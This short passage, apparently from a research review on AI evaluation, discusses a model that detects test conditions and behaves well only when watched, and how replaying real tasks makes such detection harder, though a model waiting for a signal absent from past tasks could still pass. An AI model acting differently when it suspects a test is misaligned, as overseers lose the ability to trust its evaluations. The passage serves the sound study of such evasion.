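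The model itself can be the adversary. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that looks for signs of a test and behaves well only when it finds them. Replaying real tasks makes this deception harder. Williams and colleagues found that models judged replayed conversations to be tests about as rarely as real ones, and much less often than conventional tests. But a model that waits for a signal absent from past tasks before misbehaving would still pass.
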